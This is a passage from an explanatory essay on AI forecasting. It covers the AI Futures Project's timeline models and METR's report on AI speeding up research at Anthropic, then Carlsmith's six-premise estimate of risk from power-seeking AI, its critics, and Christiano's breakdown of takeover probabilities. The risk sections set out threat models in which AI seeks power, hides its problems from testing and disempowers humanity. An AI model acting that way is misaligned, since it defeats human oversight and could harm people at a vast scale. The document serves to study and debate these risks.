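That makes the result oddly insensitive to how capable AI is today. If AI needs 15 more doublings to become a superhuman coder, they take about 40 months on this curve. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, it would need about 25 doublings, which take 46 months. The date moves by less than seven months, whereas with steady five-month doublings it would move by more than four years. titotal also objected that several quite different curves fit the few available data points about equally well, and that the authors had too little reason for choosing this one.

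Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, and that July he moved his own AGI median from 2031 to 2033. He had already set his median for the superhuman coder at 2030 instead of adopting the model's output, because he thought the model might be wrong or incomplete.

A curve of this general type has an argument behind it. An AI that can reliably notice and fix its own mistakes can keep going on a task of any length, so at some point each doubling should get easier. Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* in spring 2026 that AI had already reached this stage on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But the argument doesn't establish how much easier each doubling gets or when the effect starts, and the date depends on both. By August 2026 the group itself had listed strong disagreement about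 the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method. It said this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions", so titotal seems to have been right on that point.

### How a delay got into the newspapers

The group released a new model, the AI Futures Model, at the end of 2025. The Guardian then ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post carried similar stories.

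Kokotajlo's median moved later, from 2028 to December 2030. If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the group assumes, this is a delay of about two and a half years. But the newspapers started from 2027, which was the authors' modal year when they published the scenario. Comparing that old mode with the new median makes the delay look about a year longer, or about three and a half years if counted from the middle of 2027.

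Some of the articles used a different new number, the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. The AI Futures Project points out that this can differ a lot from the median of the model's simulations, each of which draws its inputs at random. For example, if a forecast adds two waiting times, each with a median of two years and a small chance of being very long, setting both to their medians gives four years. The median total is longer, because a long wait in either one is enough to make the total long.

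The model's website showed results for Lifland's inputs by default, and several newspapers also mistakenly reported them as Kokotajlo's view. Lifland's AGI median at the time was four years later than Kokotajlo's.

The group accepts part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. It added a note to the foreword of *AI 2027* in November 2025, seven months after the scenario came out, explaining that 2027 was a mode and that the medians were "somewhat longer".

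### Forecasting from how much AI speeds up coding

Three months after the reports of a delay, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing with new models at the fast pace seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

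Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder. He had thought AI would need to do tasks that take a human three years, with 80% reliability, but he reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The change removes about 1.6 doublings in task length, or roughly six months at his new doubling rate. So perhaps a third of the shift in his forecast came from his judgment about what the milestone requires.

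The difficulty of saying which time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder led Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, to look for something better. Their favorite replacement is coding uplift, the number of times faster that software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the contribution of AI is the uplift minus one. The simple version of the model assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. If the uplift today is $U_0$, the uplift at Automated Coder is $U_{AC}$ and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is

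$$t = d \times \log_2 \frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2, that it would be 20 at Automated Coder, and that the uplift minus one would double every five months. Growth from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

| Months from August 2026 | Uplift minus one | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2x |
| 5 | 2 | 3x |
| 10 | 4 | 5x |
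| 15 | 8 | 9x |
| 20 | 16 | 17x |
| 21 | 19 | 20x |

That puts Automated Coder in May 2028.

All three inputs are estimates. To estimate today's uplift, Kokotajlo weighed a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x, a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7x for research work in general, and a METR study that found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. If the true uplift were 1.04x and the other two inputs stayed the same, the wait would be about 44 months, until spring 2030.

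The doubling time is also partly a compromise. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported uplift from AI rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. That period included an unusually large jump in ability from Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for it gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Using 3.5 months would make the date November 2027. Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would have little effect on the growth rate, which depends on how their answers change.

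The full AI Futures Model adds feedback that the formula leaves out, in which AI speeds up its own improvement as it takes over more of the work. The model also includes a forecast based on revenue, which extrapolates the leading company's sales and uses a guess of what they would be once AI can replace its engineers. Each author weights and combines the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods.

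Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He chose the inputs by judgment each time, though, and the authors admit that they may have leaned towards numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing their inputs, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output when he chose his uplift inputs.

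### From the model's output to a forecast

Each author then adjusts the model's output to get an all-things-considered forecast. In August Kokotajlo changed little, moving the Automated Coder date one month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and at that speed the scenario would reach the milestone in mid-2027.

Lifland adjusts more, moving the coding date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of good training data. He also shortens the step from coding to TED-AI, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In January 2026, his coding median was early 2032, a year and a half later than the model's, and his TED-AI median was January 2035, a year and a half earlier. His adjustments cut the time between the two medians from about six years to about three.

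Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. With his inputs, it gave Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. He also made very long and very short takeoffs less likely. In each simulation, he randomly set the maximum length of takeoff to two years, five years, ten years or no limit, since AI would probably speed up chip-making too. He then gave a 25% chance that an unforeseen step would make takeoff last at least six months.

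These adjustments are guesses, as the authors acknowledge. Publishing them separately from the model lets readers accept one and reject the other, and leaves a record of whether the adjustments help. Looking back in August, Lifland thought his median of 2030 for the superhuman coder looked better than the old model's December 2028. The events of that autumn make this less clear.

### As fast as is technically feasible

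Before August 2026, the authors had not been clear about what their dates assumed. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for non-technical delays, such as a government slowing AI down. When the authors discussed it, they found that they hadn't thought about it much and that some of them had been assuming the opposite. They decided to make all later forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. They think this is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

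Assuming no slowdown makes the dates easier to interpret, because they reflect only what the authors think about technology. But it also makes them earlier than the same people's unconditional forecasts would be. Suppose someone gives SAR a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. Their overall chance is 0.75 × 0.55, or about 41%. The same beliefs therefore make SAR in 2027 "likely" on the group's condition but unlikely overall.

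The condition also means the forecast can't be compared directly with the group's earlier medians, only some of which allowed for delays. If governments or companies slow AI down and SAR hasn't arrived by 2030, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. The authors would welcome such a slowdown, because they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

### METR's report and the return to 2027

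*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week investigation by a small METR team, from August to October 2026, into whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team examined staff surveys and data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

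In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (One way to get this figure is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74.) In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

A doubling of overall AI progress implies a larger speed-up in the researchers' own work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. AI improves because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. They must arrive three times as fast if they used to supply half of all progress, or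 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each:

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{experiments}}$$

With the same number of experiments, labor must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so going 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this increase to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

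In August, Kokotajlo estimated coding uplift at 2. Cotra's estimate is of a different quantity, because it covers all research work, but putting 10 into the August formula shows how much the forecast depends on uplift. The uplift minus one would have to grow only from 9 to 19, a little more than one doubling, and Automated Coder would be five or six months away.

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

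| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
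| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use data from the same company and some rely on what its staff say about themselves. The date in the last row deserves particular caution. The authors ran their existing model and discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's November estimate, which left fewer than one in twenty-five even with Kokotajlo's inputs. A forecast from the remaining runs still assumes that the model works, and the model's failure in November is a reason to doubt this. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later. They investigated why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

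All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In January, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was the end of 2030. In late November he told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and might come in 2028 or 2029. In the introduction, Patel summarizes this by saying that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", which drops the uncertainty, much as newspapers did in January.

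How far to follow the group depends mainly on METR's estimate, which is shaky. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica, different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give speed-ups as low as 1.1x and as high as 2.9x, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. If the total were 1.4x and AI caused 80% of it, the part due to AI would be about 1.3x. That would be no great surprise, since Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

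The redacted evidence may well be stronger than what METR could publish, and Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, reads the report that way. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that forecasters are making a large update in November that they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that their research was speeding up.

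### Greenblatt and Cotra

Greenblatt's forecast from spring 2026 was more cautious. He put the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%, so his median is after 2028. He described his numbers as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they shift when he reconsiders them.

He had raised the estimate because several models in a row beat his expectations, and because AI had become so good at long software tasks that are easy to check. When such tasks needed few new ideas, AI could handle ones about 20 times longer than it could on METR's usual set, while he had expected four times longer. In his own trials, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on two large software projects. He didn't raise the estimate further because AI still had poor judgment about what was worth trying, and this was improving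 much more slowly than its other skills. On a research task that needed good ideas, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly by making small changes. He wrote this before METR's report, so it probably understates what he thinks now.

In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year, and 5% to AI that outperforms top human experts. Cotra had also expected AI to manage 24-hour software tasks half the time by December, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles, but that forecast was out of date within weeks. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than twice the previous best. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours, but warned that METR's measurement was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval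 of 5 to 66 hours.

In a November article, Cotra argues that naively extrapolating METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the trend keeps compounding, and shouldn't be read as Cotra's median.

Cotra's milestone for research also differs from SAR. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. Suppose a company's researchers would make one unit of progress a month without AI, AI alone would make five, and the two together make ten. If its researchers are the best in the world, the company has easily passed SAR, because AI alone makes five times as much progress as they do. It falls well short of Cotra's standard, because it would lose half its progress if it fired them. Cotra thinks that for people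 who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median wait.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | Nearly full automation of AI research | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research | A little under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | SAR, if development goes as fast as feasible | 50% before 2029 |
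| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He accepts that better AI helps with AI research, but doubts that this feedback would last long with a fixed supply of computing power and data. METR found that research had sped up over one year at one company, but Erdil thinks the evidence so far is too weak to be very confident that the acceleration will continue through many more rounds.

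## Joe Carlsmith's calculation of risk as a chain of conditional probabilities

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while at the funder Open Philanthropy. He broke the path to catastrophe into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. Most people who estimate how likely AGI is to end badly don't show how they got their number, but readers who disagree with Carlsmith's total can find the step they disagree with.

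### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. APS is a lower bar than most definitions of AGI, because a system has to excel at only some tasks.

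He worries that more power could help such a system pursue almost any goal, which would give it a reason to seek power. His six premises all concern events by 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
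| 3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
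| 6. Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith has doubts about the second premise because collections of narrow, specialized systems could do most of the work people want from AI. On the third premise, he expects it to be very hard to build an AI that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he finds it much harder to judge how difficult that is. Testing should expose many problems before deployment, unless the AI hides them.

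He gives the fourth premise 65% because many groups will be able to deploy such systems and some of them will be careless, but he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings first. He gives the fifth a lower probability because a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far less than humans losing control. He admits that he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

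The 5% estimate is narrower than what most people mean by P(doom) because it leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios in which power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe even though not all six premises hold.

### From 5% to more than 10%

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no reasons there. The probabilities of premises 3 to 6 multiply to 9.9%, so even certainty in the first two premises, which are the ones faster AI progress mainly affects, would not have taken the product above 10%. He must have raised at least one of the later probabilities or given more weight to routes outside the six premises.

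Carlsmith told one reviewer that he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise, because a world in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely than he had assumed to end in full disempowerment. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would alone bring the total to 10.3%. He told another reviewer that having so many steps might have biased the estimates downwards. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, about his move in November 2025, Carlsmith (2025) still gave a double-digit chance that frontier AI destroys or disempowers humanity.

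### How much the inputs matter

Each row below raises one of the original probabilities by ten percentage points, except the last premise, which can only go to 99%.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Timelines, 65% to 75% | 5.9% |
| Incentives, 80% to 90% | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty, 40% to 50% | 6.4% |
| High-impact failures, 65% to 75% | 5.9% |
| Disempowerment, 40% to 50% | 6.4% |
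| Catastrophe, 95% to 99% | 5.4% |
| All six | 12.5% |

No single change matters much, but all six together multiply the risk by almost two and a half. Lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether they think a premise is 40% or 50% likely, so someone who broadly agrees with Carlsmith could arrive at a risk between about 2% and 12%. His own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%, and he writes that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

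Adding ten percentage points to a premise changes the final probability most when the premise's own probability is low. Going from 40% to 50% raises the result by a quarter, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by only an eighth. This also limits how much news about AI progress can change the result. Many of the forecasts from 2026 make 65% look low for the first premise, and companies already have strong reasons to build AI that plans, but setting the first two premises to 99% and leaving the others unchanged gives 9.7%.

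### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to work through the same chain. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains ten reviewers' answers and two more added later. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters. Twenty-one superforecasters answered individually in September 2022, then discussed the questions online with others. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith) reports the final medians, from May 2023.

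| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers' median | Reviewers' range | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 70% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% to 100% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 65% | 0.1% to 90% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 73% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 57% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | under 0.1% to 100% | 40% |
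| Overall | 5% | about 3% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

(Two reviewers skipped one premise each. The lowest figure for the sixth premise may come from a misreading of the question.)

The reviewers' median probabilities are at least as high as Carlsmith's on five of the six premises and multiply to about 14%, but the median of their overall estimates is about 3%. Most of the sceptical reviewers accepted much of the argument but thought one premise was unlikely, though they differed on which. The philosopher David Wallace gave the first premise 10%. Ben Garfinkel gave alignment difficulty 15%, since it might prove easy in practice to select for AI that doesn't seek power. An anonymous software engineer gave high-impact failures 10%, expecting people to learn from earlier warnings. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave disempowerment 20%, partly because other AI systems could help stop a rogue one.

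The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek power. At the high end, Nate Soares of MIRI gave every premise at least 85%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made his own calculation in the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, which he then revised to about 4%. He was a little more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies.

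Because the probabilities are multiplied, each premise's effect on the gap between two final estimates depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, not their difference in percentage points. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, which together doubles their risk estimate relative to his. Their probabilities were lower than his by a factor of 2.6 for high-impact failures, 8 for disempowerment and 2.4 for catastrophe. Disempowerment therefore contributed more than any other premise to the gap between their final estimates.

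Among the reviewers, alignment difficulty accounts for a little under half of the spread in their risk estimates on a logarithmic scale and disempowerment for about a third, though much of that is due to Thorstad's estimates. Without Thorstad, those two premises and timelines each account for roughly a quarter. Disempowerment is the only premise that matters a lot in all of these comparisons, so the most important disagreement is whether people could still regain control after AI had done serious damage.

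The superforecasters gave the last premise 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 95%, but he considers this disagreement largely ethical because it depends on whether a future run by AI could still be good. If they had used his 95%, their medians would multiply to 0.5% instead of 0.2%, still a tenth of his overall estimate.

Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards theirs. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how well their skill carries over to questions about 2070, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he is. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view, because higher numbers from them would have made him more confident.

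### The objection to long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks calculations of this kind produce answers that are too low. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* comes from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

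Yudkowsky identifies three errors:

- People don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Anyone who had actually watched Trump win four stages would have concluded that he was a strong candidate, and raised the chances for the last two.
- People forget other routes to the same outcome, so they treat a stage as necessary when it isn't.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

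The first error is easy to make with Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to AI being hard or easy to control. If it is hard, high-impact failures and disempowerment each have a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Averaged over the two possibilities, each has a 55% chance, and multiplying those gives 30%. But the chance of both is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.425$$

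or about 43%. Once AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, the forecaster should be 82% sure that it is hard to control, and should therefore give disempowerment a 77% chance, not 55%.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies the argument to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Someone who tries to be reasonably uncertain about every step will give each a probability near 50%, which yields about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the format of the calculation.

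Soares also objects that Carlsmith's chain requires six things to go wrong for a catastrophe, so humanity survives if any one of them goes right. In Soares's own example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. These are not his own estimates, but they are no less moderate than Carlsmith's.

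### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith answers that some outcomes do need many things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Estimating the probability of such an outcome all at once hides how much it requires. In his view, a good breakdown follows the structure of the argument and states any hidden cause that links the steps as a separate premise. He thinks the case for AI risk has at least three separate parts: powerful AI arrives, alignment is difficult, and people fail to cope.

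Carlsmith doubts that he has missed many other routes, because nearly every story of an AI takeover includes strong incentives, a hard alignment problem and a loss of control. He also questions the example about survival, which works only if humanity needs all three conditions, but a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy problem.

Carlsmith is right about the method. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid if the probabilities are right, and the errors Yudkowsky describes are all in the inputs. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), likewise treats these errors as a way for a model to go wrong. One reader of Yudkowsky's post recalled that the top forecasters in a tournament he or she had entered routinely broke questions into stages.

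Soares is probably right that splitting the risk into steps lowers people's answers. In the discussion of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel had expected a couple of percent and was surprised that the six numbers multiplied to only 0.4%. Kokotajlo's six multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because of this objection. In the first round of the superforecasters' review, one person put the overall risk at 15%, but their steps multiply to 0.4%. Another put it at 5%, with steps that multiply to less than 0.01%.

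The superforecasters' group medians are less useful as evidence, because multiplying medians is unreliable, as it was for LEAP's forecasts. In May 2023 the medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.2%, below the group's overall estimate of 1%. In the first round they multiplied to 0.9%, above the overall median of 0.3%.

These comparisons also don't show whether a person's direct estimate is better than the product of their conditional probabilities. The direct estimate can be too high if a vivid story makes a disaster easy to imagine, and the product can be too low. Carlsmith's three-premise version also gives about 5%, but it isn't an independent check because he tried to keep the two versions consistent. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* argues that his chain is biased towards optimism, but recommends weighing it against a chain in which survival needs many things to go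 right, rather than replacing it.

The number of steps explains little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate and Soares's 77%. Soares got 77% using three steps and 69% using all six of Carlsmith's. The rest of the gap comes from their different beliefs about AI and people.

One of the main disagreements between Soares and Carlsmith is over warnings. Soares thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably also kill everyone, so he expects few warnings of that size. He expects people to fail to learn from any that do occur, as he thinks they failed to learn from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone stops it, and expects research bans and intense international cooperation to follow. Soares concedes that such a disaster might change minds but thinks it is unlikely because it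 would require such specific conditions. His view implies a probability near 95% for Carlsmith's fifth premise.

### Adding the date of arrival

Carlsmith's chain deals with time only through the 2070 deadline. Dividing his 5.1% by the 65% for the first premise gives a 7.9% risk if APS systems become possible by then, a single figure that covers arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2068. To let the danger depend on the date, a forecaster can combine a timeline with a separate conditional risk for each year:

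$$P(C) = \sum_t P(A_t) \times P(C \mid A_t)$$

Here *A*ₜ means that AGI first arrives in year *t*, and *C* means that it later causes a catastrophe. AGI can first arrive in only one year, so the forecaster can add up the contributions from each year. The same method works for longer periods, as in this invented example.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
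| 2027–2030 | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| 2031–2040 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 2041–2100 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Not by 2100 | 10% | – | – |
| Total | 100% | | 20% |

The first period accounts for 60% of the risk, although AGI is more likely than not to arrive later or not at all. If the forecaster comes to expect AGI later and swaps its chances of arriving in the first and third periods, to 20% and 40%, the total risk falls to 16%. Their view of how dangerous AGI would be in any given year hasn't changed.

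That result depends on the third column. If the risk were 20% in every period, the total would be 18% under both timelines. If the risk rose over time, from 10% to 20% to 30%, the total would be 20% under the later timeline and 16% under the earlier one. A forecaster who revises a timeline therefore can't tell how the total should change without a view on whether early arrival is more dangerous.

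The usual reason to think earlier AGI would be more dangerous is that researchers would have less time to learn how to control it. Carlsmith points out that 50 years is a long time to make progress on this, and Soares would give much better odds of survival if AGI came after 2070. Earlier AGI would also give governments less time to agree on rules. And it would probably come from methods like today's, in which developers select for good performance without directly controlling or understanding what an AI is aiming for.

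Early arrival may also not be worse. AGI that arrives soon is more likely to resemble current AI, which would make experiments on current AI better evidence about it. If AGI arrives later, more companies and countries could be able to build it, and Carlsmith's fourth premise depends partly on how many groups are careless. He also told Soares that the difficulty of alignment seems largely unrelated to when AGI arrives. A few years may be enough if the problem is easy, and a few extra decades may not help if it is extremely hard.

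Extra time also lowers the risk only if people use it. Someone as pessimistic as Soares about the response to warnings might expect governments to waste an extra decade, though researchers could still make progress during it. The weak correlation between early dates and high risk estimates among safety researchers doesn't establish whether more time would lower the risk.

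## Risk estimates by individual alignment researchers

Carlsmith worked towards one estimate of overall risk, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has published estimates of several different risks at once, which don't contradict each other. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI on people's ratings of its answers. He heads the Alignment Research Center, used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026.

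### Several answers to one question

People often asked Christiano how likely AI was to lead to a really bad outcome. In 2023 he replied with a post, *My views on “doom”*, which gave separate probabilities for separate outcomes:

- 22% for an AI takeover
- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labor obsolete
- 46% for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years

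*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks down his estimates. The 22% chance of an AI takeover consists of a 15% chance that AI systems built by people take over and a 7% chance that those systems don't, but build smarter ones that later do. The 20% chance of mass deaths consists of 11% for deaths caused by a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% chance of a ruined future combines the 22% for takeovers, the 9% for other mass deaths, and 15% for futures that people ruin in some other way, such as by collectively going crazy as technology changes too fast.

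The three headline numbers overlap, so they can't be added up, but the parts fit into one table.

| | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans survive the ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover, but an irreversibly damaged future | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Neither | – | 54% | 54% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Christiano could honestly have given his P(doom) as 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome counted as doom. One reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80–90%, had assumed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, and so had greatly overestimated how much they disagreed.

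The table slightly simplifies Christiano's estimates. He put a ten-year limit on his estimates for deaths but not on those for takeovers. When another reader noticed this, he replied that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years anyway, and that his views weren't precise enough for the distinction. The 54% isn't the chance of a good future either. A reader of *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* gives the example of a dictatorship under a single immortal person. That would be bad, but whether it was irreversible would depend on the dictator's psychology.

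All these estimates assume that people try to prevent a disaster. Christiano thought the chance that AI systems built by people take over would be about 50% instead of 15% without any such effort. If nobody ever made an effort, he put the chance of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90%. But he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent assumption, because a company that fixes its AI so that customers will buy it is already making some effort.

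He also warned that the numbers had only "0.5 significant figures", and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next without having learned anything new. He said only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

### The November 2026 statements

Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that when Christiano joined the OpenAI board, he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave numerical estimates of this risk in November, first in public lectures in Toronto and then on a podcast. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosted the lectures, which AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) lists for 9–11 November.

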